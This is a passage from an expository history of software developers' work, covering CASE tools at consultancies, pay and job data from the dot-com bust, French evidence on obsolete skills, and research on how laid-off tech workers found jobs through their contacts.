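Wanda Orlikowski, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, studied how CASE tools affected the people who had to use them, which productivity figures reveal little about. She did so at a firm where the tools did take hold, a multinational software consultancy she calls Beta in *The Duality of Technology* (1991). It had more than 13,000 consultants, about 200 offices and $600 million in fees in 1987. She spent eight months there, watched five projects for about four weeks each, and conducted 120 interviews of about an hour and a half with people at every level. She chose the projects because they used the tools, so the study describes heavy users, not a typical software firm.

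Beta's senior managers wanted shorter projects with fewer consultants on each, and more consultants under each senior manager. They also wanted to depend less on technical knowledge. Clients owned many kinds of computer, so consultants had needed to know a range of languages, databases and operating systems, and this knowledge went out of date quickly.

About 3 per cent of the staff, the "technical consultants", built the tools. The "functional consultants", who made up most of the rest and built systems for clients, had to use them on all large projects. Before the tools arrived, a functional consultant designing a screen placed each field by hand, styled it and checked it against the firm's conventions. Afterwards the consultant typed in a list of fields, and the tool arranged them. To add a missing field, the consultant updated the list and ran the tool again. This saved much tedious work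 but limited consultants to the layouts that the tool's builders had foreseen. Consultants under pressure to meet deadlines would tell clients that a screen had to look a certain way because of the tools, without mentioning that they could still design one by hand.

One manager said, "We are no longer dependent on the knowledge in people's heads." Another valued the common vocabulary because "we can substitute people on projects easily". These managers had largely achieved something close to the deskilling that Kraft accused managers of in the 1970s. However, they had prepared for more than a decade with a standard method that filled fourteen volumes. Consultants had often ignored the method when it existed only on paper, but the tools let managers enforce it.

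The new division of labour caused bad feeling. In *Division Among the Ranks* (1989), Orlikowski reports that the tools changed who depended on whom within project teams. Developers split into camps that resented and stereotyped each other, fought over territory, and resorted to coercion and rebellion. Truman, summarising the study, describes social barriers between the technical group that maintained the tools and the functional group that worked with them. The functional consultants had lost standing as well as discretion. They no longer needed to understand a client's computer, and they had to ask a colleague to alter the tool.

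On one project, the consultants found the tools so restrictive that they secretly bypassed them for about a month. When managers found out, they told the consultants that they weren't team players. But the consultants persuaded their project managers that the tools were too restrictive, and technical consultants modified them. Orlikowski found that the people best able to consider other ways of working had computer science degrees or had built systems without the tools. New recruits, who had neither advantage, learned to develop systems only through the tools and acquired what she calls a "trained incapacity" to do it any other way.

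This may be the study's most important finding for careers. A recruit could be productive at Beta for years while learning less of the trade than a predecessor had. The loss would matter only when that recruit wanted to work for a firm without Beta's tools. Beta sold the tools to clients, so the skill had some outside market, but Orlikowski did not follow the consultants into later jobs or measure their pay.

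### The same kind of tool in an oil company

*Radical and Incremental Innovations in Systems Development* (1991) compares a firm called SoftCo with the computing division of ChemCo, a petroleum and chemicals company. SoftCo's staff numbers, revenue and interview count match Beta's. At ChemCo, Orlikowski studied all nine projects that used CASE tools and conducted 40 interviews in the division, which had about 320 people.

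The two companies' tools did much the same things, but the effects differed. At SoftCo, an analyst said there had been "no real changes" except more efficiency, consistency and standardisation. The tools reproduced a method everyone already knew. ChemCo had no standard method, and its managers bought CASE tools as part of a plan to replace each department's separate systems with shared data. One employee said the company had a huge number of customer databases. Its developers had to learn to design systems around data instead of business processes, and to negotiate the meaning of shared data with other teams. They mostly made the change, but the rest of the company resisted because department heads didn't want to share their data or pay for systems that would benefit other departments.

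Two companies are too few to show which pattern was more common, but the comparison suggests that a tool's features are a poor basis for predicting what will happen to developers. Both sets of tools could draw diagrams and generate code, yet one employer used its tools to make experienced staff easier to replace, while the other needed its staff to learn new skills.

In interviews, clients and project managers at SoftCo said that the systems they built with CASE tools were larger and more complex than they would otherwise have been. Clients therefore seem to have used some of the labour saved to get more software, even though SoftCo's managers had asked their own staff to build the tools so that each project would need fewer people. Orlikowski gives no count of the hours, so this remains an impression.

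### Satisfaction among those who stayed

Automation did not reduce job satisfaction for everyone. Truman cites a 1986 study in which 4GLs increased it. *Job Satisfaction of Information Technology Workers* (McMurtrey, Grover and colleagues, 2002) surveyed people who worked with CASE tools about what they wanted from their careers. Those who mainly wanted to exercise technical skill were more satisfied than those who mainly wanted to manage. However, those who wanted to manage were more satisfied when their tools were more sophisticated, perhaps because more capable tools left more time for the planning and coordination they enjoy.

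McMurtrey and colleagues suggest that a well-chosen tool could both ease staff shortages and reduce turnover. Their survey can't establish this because it missed anyone who had disliked the tools enough to leave, as some of Beta's rebels might have.

### What lasted, and for whom

Most of the branded 4GLs and CASE tools faded, but some ways of programming by description became permanent. Gorelik names SQL, spreadsheets and report builders as what came of the 4GL wave, although the first versions of SQL and the spreadsheet date from the 1970s. SQL is a language for asking questions of a database, and the sales manager's request is still a single statement in it:

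`SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE year = 1985 GROUP BY region`

SQL worked with many vendors' databases, so developers who learned it could use the skill at another employer, while expertise in one vendor's 4GL was useful only as long as customers kept the product. Developers who moved towards analysis or database work probably gained most, along with the small group who built the tools. Accountants and managers also gained, since they could now produce many of their own figures. The people most likely to lose out were programmers who mainly wrote routine reports and had no other marketable skills, and recruits who knew only their employer's tool.

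COBOL programmers did better than the forecasts of the 1980s implied. In the late 1990s employers faced a shortage of programmers, partly because many old systems stored the year as two digits and had to be fixed before 2000. Much of that code was in COBOL, so people who could still read it were in demand.

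## The dot-com bust: who lost work, who left and what it did to pay

The year 2000 problem gave COBOL programmers a few good years, but it also led companies to buy new computers and software earlier than they otherwise would have. After the date change, they had little need to buy more for some time. Meanwhile, investors lost faith in internet companies whose share prices had far outpaced their results. The NASDAQ, where many American technology firms list their shares, peaked in March 2000 and lost more than half its value by December.

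The dot-com bust was a downturn, at least at first. Employers cut staff because they had lost funding and orders, not because a new tool had made developers unnecessary. The bust is much better documented than the arrival of compilers or CASE tools because by the 1990s researchers could use payroll records to follow the same people for years.

### Jobs lost and regained

In *Crash and reboot* (2010), Mann and Luo, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, count high-tech jobs in Silicon Valley and in the rest of the United States. They define the Valley as six counties around San Francisco Bay. They report that between 1995 and 2000, investors put about $65 billion of venture capital into the Valley, nearly a third of the national total, and high-tech employers there added about 172,000 jobs. Over the next four years, the Valley lost about 140,000 high-tech jobs.

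| | 2000 | 2004 | 2008 | Change 2000–2004 | Change 2004–2008 | Change 2000–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech jobs, Silicon Valley | 544,000 | 404,000 | 436,000 | −25.8% | +7.9% | −19.9% |
| High-tech jobs, rest of the US | 6.98 million | 6.07 million | 6.54 million | −13.0% | +7.8% | −6.2% |
| All US jobs | 129.9 million | 129.3 million | 134.8 million | −0.5% | +4.3% | +3.8% |

Employment in Silicon Valley held up into early 2001, months after share prices had collapsed. Unemployment in Santa Clara County, at the centre of the Valley, rose from 2.4 per cent in December 2000 to 7.0 per cent a year later. The national recession ended in November 2001, but about 60 per cent of the Valley's high-tech job losses came in 2002, and the decline continued through 2004.

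These figures cover everyone who works in a high-tech industry, which Mann and Luo define as one where technology workers make up at least a quarter of the staff. The figures therefore include assembly workers in a chip factory but leave out programmers at a bank. Figures for individual industries give a better idea of what happened to people who wrote software.

| Industry | Valley, 2000–2004 | Valley, 2004–2008 | Rest of US, 2000–2004 | Rest of US, 2004–2008 |
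|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems design | −28.4% | +27.5% | −11.4% | +26.6% |
| Software publishers | −5.7% | −1.3% | −12.0% | +12.7% |
| Internet, telecoms and data processing | −39.8% | +5.5% | −22.8% | −7.4% |
| Semiconductors and components | −33.3% | −6.0% | −33.4% | −3.7% |

Computer systems design firms build and support systems for other companies, so they are the closest of these to contract programming. In the Valley, their employment fell by 28.4 per cent and then rose by 27.5 per cent from that lower base, leaving them with 9 per cent fewer jobs in 2008 than in 2000. In the rest of the country, they had 12 per cent more. Only about 7 per cent of American high-tech jobs were in the Valley in 2000, so the collapse there is a poor guide to what most American developers went through. Chip-making, by contrast, lost a third of its jobs everywhere and was still shrinking in 2008.

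The new jobs were often at different companies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment in Silicon Valley high-tech businesses, 2000–2009* (2011) follows about 2,600 Valley firms that started in 2000, at the peak of the boom. Those in internet services, telecoms and data processing began with about 7,000 jobs, and by 2009 the firms still operating had fewer than 1,200. A developer who joined one of these firms in 2000 would probably have needed a new employer even if total employment in the industry had not changed.

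Jobs returned more slowly than profits. Profits at the Valley's 150 largest companies rose by 170 per cent between 2003 and 2004, and by another 18 per cent the following year, but hiring stayed modest. Mann and Luo explain that companies had learned to manage with fewer people during the bust, through automation and outsourcing, some of it overseas. When business improved, they put off hiring full-time staff until they had to, preferred highly skilled candidates, and did much of their expansion in cheaper parts of the country, so some of the work never came back to the Valley. The recovery may have been somewhat stronger than the job count suggests, since the count leaves out self-employed contractors.

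### Two official figures for pay

The Bureau published two accounts of Silicon Valley pay within six months, and they seem to contradict each other. Mann and Nunes (2009), in *After the Dot-Com Bubble*, report that average pay in the Valley's high-tech industries rose by 36 per cent between 2001 and 2008. Mann and Luo report that it fell by 13.5 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Amar Mann co-wrote both accounts, which use the same census of employers' payroll returns.

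The arithmetic reconciles them almost completely:

| | Average pay at the start | Average pay in 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mann and Nunes: from 2001, in each year's own dollars | $97,344 | $132,351 | +36.0% |
| The same, but starting from 2000 | $120,064 | $132,351 | +10.2% |
| With Mann and Luo's slightly lower 2008 average | $120,064 | about $128,500 | +7% |
| With inflation of about 24 per cent removed | $120,064 | $103,850 | −13.5% |

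The $128,500 is Mann and Luo's total of $56.0 billion in wages divided by the number of jobs. It differs slightly from Mann and Nunes's average because the two reports don't cover exactly the same employers. Inflation accounts for about 20 points of the gap between the headline figures, and the choice of starting year accounts for about 26. Mann and Nunes started in 2001, so they missed a 19 per cent fall over the previous twelve months.

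Salaries rarely fall by a fifth in a year, so the drop probably came from stock options, which let employees buy the company's shares at a fixed price. The census counts gains from options as wages. If a developer with a steady salary of $90,000 made $60,000 by using her options in 2000, the census would record her pay as $150,000 that year and $90,000 the next.

Average pay at the Valley's computer manufacturers fell from $222,965 in 2000 to $122,864 in 2001, which fits this explanation. Mann and Luo mention competition and automation as reasons for lower pay in such industries, but neither seems able to nearly halve pay within a year. At computer manufacturers in the rest of the country, where huge option gains were presumably rarer, average pay after inflation was slightly higher in 2004 than in 2000.

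The fall was a real loss for anyone who had treated option gains as part of a normal income, perhaps when taking out a mortgage, but it is much weaker evidence about the price of a developer's labour. In computer systems design, average pay after inflation was 13 per cent lower in 2008 than in 2000 in Silicon Valley. Elsewhere it was only 4 per cent lower, and the industry came out of the bust with more jobs.

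Both averages also leave out people who had lost their jobs, so they rise when employers lay off lower-paid staff. Mann and Nunes attribute part of their 36 per cent rise to heavier job losses among middle-wage workers than among the highest paid. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2006) reported that lower-skill technology jobs were leaving the region, which would have raised average pay there too.

### What happened to California's tech workers

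The Sphere Institute, a policy research group in the San Francisco Bay Area, followed nearly a million individual Californian workers through nine years of quarterly payroll records. Two newspapers reported the results in October 2004. *Toll of Tech Bust in California Has Been Severe, Survey Shows* (Thurm, 2004) covered the study for the *Wall Street Journal*, and *finally, a truthful report out of Silicon Valley* (Matloff, 2004) reprinted the San Jose *Mercury News* story in a newsletter about foreign labour and offshoring.

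The table shows where people who worked for Californian technology companies in early 2000 were by the end of 2003.

| Position at the end of 2003 | Share | Change in pay since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| At a technology company in California | a little under half | up 11% after inflation |
| At another kind of employer in California | nearly a quarter | flat or lower, often by 10–30% |
| On no Californian payroll | 28% | unknown |

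California's payroll records can't establish exactly how many of the original group left the field. The 28 per cent who disappeared from the payrolls include people who moved to another state, became self-employed, retired or had no work. The share who left the field would be about a quarter if all of them had found technology jobs elsewhere, and just over half if none had. The *Mercury News* therefore overstated the findings in saying that half of the state's tech workers had "left the field".

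Matloff, a long-standing critic of official claims about labour shortages in computing, took the study to suggest that half of the Valley's programmers and engineers were working outside their fields. He conceded that some who had left California might be doing technical work. But Sphere's figures cover all technology company employees across the state, including accountants and receptionists, so they can't support a claim about programmers in particular.

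Some of the quarter who moved to other kinds of employer may have stayed in the same occupation. Sphere classified people by employer, so a programmer who went from a start-up to a hospital's computing department counted as having left technology. Such moves may have been common, since Bai, Li and Ma found in *Thy Bust, My Boom* that firms outside technology grew in regions with mass tech layoffs.

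Berni Ai-Kuo was one of the former tech workers the *Mercury News* interviewed. Hewlett-Packard laid her off in 2003 after eight years as a senior executive. She then worked for herself in business development, real estate, marketing and antiques, for about half her former pay. When a company offered her another technology job, she turned it down because she preferred her new balance between work and home. In payroll data she would have "vanished" just like someone who had given up looking for work.

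Many of the people who left had also arrived recently. Nearly a third of the people working at Californian technology companies in early 2000 had not been working in the state in 1995, and another quarter had been working there for other kinds of employer. These newcomers were more likely than the rest to leave after 2000. Michael Dardia, who led the study, said that many had joined the boom "and then went back whence they came". Someone who left a bank's computing department for a technology company in 1998 and returned to a similar bank job in 2002 would have left the technology sector but continued their career.

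Neither newspaper reports how many people leave technology companies over four ordinary years, which would be a useful comparison. Dardia instead compared the results with his earlier study of another bad period. More than two-thirds of southern California's aerospace workers left or lost their jobs at some point between 1989 and 1994, after cuts in defence spending, and those who left the industry also lost income.

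The figures on pay are more reliable than the figures on leaving, because they compare the same people's earnings at two dates. More than 40 per cent of the workers had lower incomes at the end than at the start. The largest losses were among people from semiconductor companies. Those who went into health care earned 31 per cent less after inflation, and those who went into business services earned 38 per cent less. A quarter of all the workers, and two in five of those who ended up outside technology, had been unemployed for at least three months.

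A given developer would not necessarily have lost 30 per cent by leaving or gained 11 per cent by staying, because the people who stayed tended to be more skilled and better paid to begin with. Many of those who left had no offer from a technology company and would have been out of work if they hadn't taken a worse-paid job in another industry.

Sphere found an 11 per cent rise in pay for those who stayed, while Mann and Luo report a 15.8 per cent fall in average Valley pay from 2000 to 2004. The results differ partly because Sphere covered the whole state and left newcomers out of the comparison. They may also use different types of average. The *Mercury News* gives the Sphere study's earlier pay figures as medians (the pay of the person in the middle), and a few enormous option gains in 2000 would raise the mean a great deal but hardly affect the median. If the 11 per cent rise is also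 a median, a typical developer who kept a technology job did reasonably well in the bust, while the mean fell because a small number of very large gains had disappeared.

Public help for the others was limited. Mike Curran, who ran a retraining programme in Sunnyvale, said it had retrained about 1,000 people a year for four years, roughly a quarter of those who asked. He added that adults with Silicon Valley rents and mortgages could not afford to spend a year in training. Dardia thought the system was designed for other kinds of workers, since unemployment insurance was meant for short interruptions in work and retraining for people with few skills.

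### French graduates who joined the boom

Sphere's records end in 2003, too soon to show whether the bust did lasting damage. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) followed skilled workers in France until 2015 and is the best evidence on what a technology boom does to the careers of those who join it.

Hombert and Matray used the payroll data that French employers have to file, which the statistical office links from year to year for one person in 24. They selected people who took their first full-time job by the age of 30, in a managerial or professional occupation. The share of these entrants who started in information and communication technology (ICT) rose from 17 to 31 per cent during the boom, then fell back to 19 per cent. Older workers hardly moved between sectors, so the boom drew in new graduates far more than it did experienced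 people from other sectors.

The main group started work between 1998 and 2001. Hombert and Matray compared those whose first job was in ICT with those who started in other sectors, using this equation:

log *wᵢₜ* = *αₜ* + *βₜ*ICT*ᵢ* + *γₜXᵢ* + *εᵢₜ*

*wᵢₜ* is the pay of person *i* in year *t*, and ICT*ᵢ* is 1 if their first job was in ICT and 0 if not. *Xᵢ* stands for sex, age at entry, year of entry and broad occupation, *αₜ* covers whatever affected everyone in that year, and *εᵢₜ* is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient of interest is *βₜ*, the pay gap in year *t* between people who started in ICT and people who started elsewhere, after controlling for *Xᵢ*. People are classified by their first job even if they later change sector, so someone who left ICT in 2002 still counts as an ICT entrant.

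| Year | Pay of ICT entrants compared with similar entrants elsewhere |
|---|---|
| First job (1998–2001) | +4.6% |
| 2002 | +3.0% |
| 2006 | −2.5% |
| 2010 | −5.1% |
| 2015 | −6.2% |

This loss is relative and doesn't mean that anyone's pay fell. If a graduate outside ICT started on €38,000 and reached €60,000 by 2015, a similar graduate who joined ICT would have started on nearly €40,000 and reached about €56,000. Despite their higher early pay, ICT entrants earned about €18,400 less over the whole period, when Hombert and Matray discounted later earnings at 5 per cent a year.

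The wage data contain no sign of a few big winners who might have made the gamble worthwhile. Pay grew more slowly for ICT entrants throughout the range of outcomes, by 10.5 points near the bottom and by 12.1 points three-quarters of the way up. Hombert and Matray had no data on stock options, which mattered a great deal in California. As a substitute, they credited each firm's profits to its chief executive, or shared them among its skilled staff. This made little difference to the results, but it would not capture a windfall from selling shares at the top of the market.

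### Ruling out weaker recruits and weak demand

The simplest explanation for the gap is selection. The boom may have attracted less able people, and high demand may have hidden this until 2001. Another possibility is that demand for ICT workers never recovered, which would have held down pay across the sector. Hombert and Matray's own explanation is that skills acquired during the boom lost their value. To distinguish between these explanations, they looked at people who had entered ICT just before the boom and just after it.

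| | Started 1994–1996 | Started 1998–2001 | Started 2003–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in 2015 if the boom attracted weaker recruits | no gap | lower pay | no gap |
| Expected in 2015 if demand stayed weak | lower pay | lower pay | lower pay |
| Expected in 2015 if boom-time skills lost value | lower pay | lower pay | no gap |
| Found in 2015 | 6.2% lower | 6.2% lower | no significant gap |

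People who chose ICT in 1995 did so before the boom began, so they can't have been drawn in by it. They started on about the same pay as similar people outside ICT, were 6.7 per cent ahead at the peak, and ended up as far behind as those who joined later. This is strong evidence against the idea that the boom cohort was simply less able. The spread of outcomes is further evidence, because an influx of weak recruits should have lowered the bottom of the range much more than the top, and that did not happen.

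The people who started between 2003 and 2005 began about 2 per cent behind and caught up. They had been working for less time by 2015 than the boom cohort, but this doesn't explain the contrast, because the boom cohort was already 5 per cent behind in 2010, at about the same stage of their careers. Perhaps only unusually committed graduates went into ICT straight after the crash, in which case their ability might explain why they caught up. Their lower starting pay gives little reason to think so, but employers can't fully judge ability at an interview.

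Job loss was more common in the boom cohort, but it explains little of their lost pay growth. ICT entrants were 4.6 percentage points more likely than others to move to a lower-paid job at a new employer within four years. Hombert and Matray found that such moves explained at most 0.7 of the 10.5 points of lost pay growth. Most of the loss built up while people stayed in the same job. Even ICT entrants who were still with their first employer in 2015 had fallen 8.1 points behind people in other sectors who had also stayed with theirs.

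Hombert and Matray also considered whether so many people of the same age had joined ICT at once that there were later too few management posts for them. They found no sign that technical staff from the boom cohort were less likely to be promoted than those who started after the boom.

### The case for obsolete skills

If outdated technical knowledge caused the loss, people in the most technical jobs should have lost the most, and they did. Among those who started in ICT during the boom, the loss was confined to people in scientific and engineering occupations. Those who started in business and management roles kept pace with their counterparts in other sectors. Within ICT, the loss was also greater at firms where technical staff made up more of the skilled workforce. Engineers at similarly technical firms in other sectors did not fall behind in this way.

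The evidence is indirect, because payroll records do not show which languages or systems anybody knew. It would be stronger if it compared developers who spent 1999 learning a product that soon disappeared with those who learned one that lasted. Another possibility is that employers gave generous raises in the boom and made up for them later with small ones. That might explain why the ICT entrants lost their lead, but it less easily explains why they went on to fall 6 per cent behind. Of the explanations that Hombert and Matray tested, obsolete skills fit the evidence best.

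*Beware of tech bubbles* (Hombert and Matray, 2020), a summary for general readers, calls skill obsolescence the "leading hypothesis", though it does not claim that the boom and bust themselves made the skills obsolete. Rapid technical change may have both attracted investors to the sector and shortened the useful life of what its staff were learning. If so, the harm to careers was partly due to changing tools, and a developer who kept the same job throughout the downturn could still fall behind as the technology moved on.

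The latest version of the paper, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026), reaches the same conclusion about skills and adds that, during the boom, investors put a disproportionate amount into the firms whose workers would later see the largest falls in productivity. Hombert, who still puts the long-run gap at 6 per cent, says on his website that it is concentrated in firms that attracted a lot of capital. Generous funding was therefore a bad sign for a recruit's later pay, though it presumably helped make the first offer attractive. In the 2019 version, the loss was as large for people who had joined firms with rapidly growing sales as for the whole group.

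The results may not carry over fully to American developers. The study's definition of ICT includes telecoms and hardware as well as software. Its data also leave out anyone who moved abroad or became self-employed, including any French engineer who made a fortune in California, much as the earlier data left out the missing Californians. But the loss was at least as large among people who started in the French offices of American companies, so weak French firms were not the only cause.

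### Students turned away, then came back

American students reacted to the layoffs by choosing other subjects. In the Computing Research Association's annual survey of university departments that award doctorates, the number of new computer science majors roughly halved between 2000 and 2007. Degrees fell later, because students who had enrolled during the boom took several years to finish. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, the number of bachelor's degrees in computing fell from about 59,000 in 2003–04 to about 38,000 in 2008–09. The number did not pass its earlier peak until about 2015.

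Students who followed the headlines tended to get the timing wrong, since a degree takes about four years. Those who chose computer science in 1999 because of the boom graduated in 2003, when Silicon Valley was still losing jobs. If a student had ignored the layoffs and started the degree in 2003, they would have graduated in 2007, after three years of growth and with fewer classmates competing for jobs. The French graduates who avoided the long-run loss of pay were also those who entered the sector soon after the crash.

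## How laid-off tech workers found new work: contacts and other industries

Payroll records show where people worked after the dot-com bust but not how they found those jobs. Carrie Lane, an anthropologist of work at California State University, Fullerton, went to Dallas, Texas, in 2001 to study office life at internet companies. She told San Roman, a reporter at the *OC Weekly*, that when she arrived "everybody was out of work", so she spent three years observing job seekers instead.

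Lane interviewed 75 laid-off tech workers, many more than once, for one to four hours at a time. Cal State Fullerton's *Layoffs in the White-Collar World* puts the number she met at more than 300, while Lane's *Man enough to let my wife support me* (2009) gives more than 400. About 70 per cent of the interviewees were men, and all but one had a degree. Most had earned between $40,000 and $100,000 a year as programmers, website designers, project managers or executives. A 2003 survey of laid-off tech workers in the area found that the average job search took about 14 months.

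Many of the laid-off tech workers earned money in the meantime by waiting tables, stocking shelves or delivering flowers, but still called themselves unemployed because they counted only a full-time, well-paid job in or near their profession as work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would have recorded them as re-employed.

### Networking events and the "company of one"

American professionals have long avoided government employment offices and set up their own job clubs. The Forty Plus Club, for executives and professionals over 40, started in New York in 1939. These clubs once lent members desks and equipment. By 2001 most job seekers had a computer and a mobile phone, so the clubs' successors offered introductions and advice instead. According to Carter's review of Lane's book *A Company of One*, churches hosted many of the Dallas events. Others were early breakfasts or happy hours. Lane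 went to some groups every week for more than six months.

People found companionship and information at these events, but they also felt steady pressure to stay cheerful. Regulars called job hunting "the hardest job you'll ever have" and learned to present themselves as a brand, whatever their prospects. Lane dislikes this advice because so much of a job seeker's situation is beyond their control.

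Most of her interviewees thought of themselves as a "company of one", a one-person business that sells its services to one employer after another. They saw even a permanent job as a temporary contract, and saw no disgrace in losing it. Management writers had promoted this idea since the 1970s, and it suited employers who wanted to cut staff freely, but it also matched tech workers' experience. Most of them had lost jobs before, some of them three times. Mike Barnard, a digital media specialist, found contract work at a large corporation that dismissed its contractors whenever quarterly earnings fell short and rehired them a few weeks later. He eventually started his own company, which was doing well in its fifth year.

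The belief protected people's pride, since a database manager without a job could still call himself a database manager, but it also left them with nobody to blame but themselves. Ed Donnelly, a programmer in his fifties, lost his job at a telecommunications company in September 2001, when his specialism was already going out of date. He earned certificates in newer kinds of programming while working part-time in shops. By 2009 he had given up hope of programming again, and he told Lane that failing to keep his skills current was "my fault, not anybody else's".

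### Who paid for the search

Just over half of the area's laid-off tech workers had a working spouse, despite the talk of self-reliance. Will Ericsson, a technology executive whose wife was also an executive, said his search could take as long as it needed to, and it took 13 months. Alex Brodsky, who designed the structure of websites, and his wife, a teacher, filed for bankruptcy after medical bills used up their family's savings. They still agreed that he would not take the first full-time tech job he could get. About a year later he found one he called a "perfect fit", and he was still there in 2009.

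Relying on a spouse moved some of the risk to the spouse's career. Erica Roth's husband had an exhausting job at a hospital and could have left with a severance payment if she had still been working, but after her layoff he felt he had to stay. About a quarter of the men Lane interviewed, and more than 40 per cent of the women, had no partner to rely on.

Lane (2010), in *If the shoe ain't your size, it ain't gonna fit*, describes what had become of nine of the interviewees by 2009, during the next recession:

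| Position in 2009 | People |
|---|---|
| In work, on higher pay than before the layoff | 3 |
| In full-time professional work, at a fraction of their former pay | 3 |
| Out of work after another layoff | 1 |
| In a sales job at $9 an hour | 1 |
| At home with children, and looking for contract work | 1 |

According to Carter, the three with lower pay had lost a third to a half of their former salaries. Between 2004 and 2009, the nine went through four layoffs and more than a dozen job changes. Three of their eight marriages had ended or were ending. Lane chose these nine because their stories featured prominently in her book, so the proportions can't be applied to laid-off tech workers in general. But they do show how much outcomes could differ among people who lost similar jobs in the same city.

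### Weak ties

Lane's fieldwork can't show whether the networking events helped anyone find a job. She looked for job seekers at the events, so she was likely to miss people who found work with a couple of phone calls. She also had no comparison group of similar people who didn't attend.

The usual argument for networking comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who wrote in 1973 that "weak ties", or casual acquaintances, help people more than close friends do when they look for work. Close friends tend to know each other and hear the same news. An acquaintance's circle overlaps less with one's own, as MIT News explains. If a programmer's five best friends all work at the same telecoms company, they will probably know of the same vacancies, but a former classmate who works at a hospital may know of several others.

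In some later studies of large online networks, people were more likely to join a close friend's employer than an acquaintance's, which seemed to contradict Granovetter. But two friends who trained together and live in the same city may well end up at the same company without either having helped the other. To separate the effect of help from that of similarity, a researcher would have to assign friends and acquaintances at random.

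Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job* recounts how LinkedIn's engineers, while adjusting the program that recommends "People You May Know", randomly gave some users more suggestions of close contacts and others more suggestions of distant ones. Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn, Sinan Aral of MIT and three colleagues analysed the results in 2022. Between 2015 and 2019, the experiments covered more than 20 million people, who made about two billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs.

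Users were free to ignore the suggestions, and an outgoing person might both accept more of them and find work more easily. The researchers therefore used only the differences in new connections that the random assignment had caused. They measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was how often the two people exchanged messages. The other was the share of their contacts that they had in common:

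strength = *M* / (*D₁* + *D₂* − *M* − 2)

*M* is the number of contacts the two people share, and *D₁* and *D₂* are the numbers of contacts each has. Subtracting 2 leaves the pair themselves out of the count. If one person has 100 contacts, the other has 150 and they share 10, the strength is 10/238, or about 4 per cent.

The results largely supported Granovetter. New contacts with whom people exchanged the fewest messages were the most likely to lead to a job. A new connection became more useful as the number of mutual contacts rose to about ten, and less useful beyond that. Weak ties also led to more job applications in industries that use a lot of software, while strong ties led to more in industries that use little. The researchers could measure only applications for this last result because the later experiments were too recent to track who got jobs.

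The findings are less encouraging than they sound for someone who has just lost a job. Any single new connection led to a job well under 1 per cent of the time, and the researchers counted a job only if the two people had been connected for at least a year before one joined the other's employer. They also did not single out people who had lost their jobs. The experiment is good evidence for making acquaintances while still in work, but it provides little evidence about contacts made at a church breakfast a month after a layoff.

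### Former colleagues who are still in work

Several European studies of displaced workers used payroll records to reconstruct whom they had worked with. In *People I Know*, Cingano and Rosolia (2012) compared workers in northern Italy who lost their jobs in the same firm closure but had different colleagues from earlier jobs. For example, two clerks at a bankrupt firm face the same local economy, but one may have far more former colleagues who are employed. Comparing them rules out many other explanations for a difference in how they fare, though the clerks could still differ in ability.

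Cingano and Rosolia found that workers were unemployed for about 8 per cent less time when the share of their former colleagues who had jobs was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is a typical difference between one person and the average). On a 14-month search like those in Dallas, that would be about five weeks. Former colleagues helped more if they had recently looked for a job, and if their new employer was nearby and used similar technology. An earlier version, *People I Know*, adds that contacts in better positions did little to shorten the search but raised starting pay. In that version, stronger ties between colleagues also sped up re-employment, which doesn't quite match the LinkedIn results. Perhaps displaced workers need contacts who will vouch for them as much as contacts who know about new openings.

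Saygin, Weber and Weynandt (2021) found that displaced workers in Austria got the most help from former colleagues at expanding firms. A firm was twice as likely to hire a displaced worker who had once worked with one of its staff as one who had not. The chance that any one firm will hire a given person is tiny, so doubling it matters only to someone with links to many firms. An earlier version of the study, *Coworkers, Networks and Job Search Outcomes*, reports that 21 per cent of displaced workers found a job at a firm with a connection to their old workplace.

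These studies cover all kinds of workers, so the effect may be larger or smaller for developers. Gyetvai and Zhu (2021) found in *Coworker Networks and the Role of Occupations in Job Finding* that the most useful contacts in Hungary varied with skill. People in low-skill jobs got the most help from former colleagues in exactly the same occupation, which may not be true of programmers.

### When everyone loses their job at once

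All this evidence concerns contacts who have jobs, but in Dallas in 2002 many of a tech worker's contacts were out of work. Lane had gone to professional events hoping to meet chief executives and kept meeting job seekers hoping to do the same. In *Labor market networks and recovery from mass layoffs*, Hellerstein, Kutzbach and Neumark (2019) explain that people with jobs hear about vacancies at work and can recommend a friend to their employer, while people without jobs can do neither and want the same vacancies for themselves.

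An invented example shows how these effects combine. A developer has 40 former colleagues, and in a normal year 38 of them have jobs. Each of the 38 has a 5 per cent chance of hearing about a suitable vacancy in a given month, so together they hear of 1.9 a month on average. The developer shares these leads with the two colleagues who are also looking, and gets one about every seven weeks. After a wave of layoffs, 28 have jobs and 12 are looking. Firms are hiring half as much, so each employed colleague's monthly chance of hearing about a vacancy falls to 2.5 per cent. The group now hears of 0.7 leads a month and splits them 13 ways, so she waits more than 18 months for one. Her share of the leads has fallen by more than 90 per cent, although the number of her contacts with jobs has fallen by only about a quarter.

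Hellerstein and colleagues tested whether networks failed in this way, using data on American workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2005 and 2012. They had no record of friendships, so they treated neighbours as potential contacts. Hiring collapsed during the 2008 recession and fewer neighbours had jobs, but a neighbour who worked at a firm that was hiring helped as much as before. For the developer in the example, this would mean fewer leads, each as useful as before. The effect came mainly from low earners, who tend to look for work close to home, so a study of neighbours probably misses most of the contacts that matter to a developer.

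After a slump in one industry, the most useful contacts are likely to be people outside it. A programmer's friends from a failed telecoms company may all be competing for the same few jobs, while an acquaintance who runs computer systems for a retail chain works for a company that still has money to spend.

### Firms outside technology that gained staff

Firms outside technology grew where tech companies had made large cuts. Bai and colleagues measured this growth using confidential Census Bureau records. They define a mass tech layoff as a staff cut of at least 30 per cent in one year, between 2001 and 2004, by a technology firm with more than 50 staff in a commuting zone. A commuting zone is an area where people both live and work. They count computer hardware, communications and electronics as technology, as well as software.

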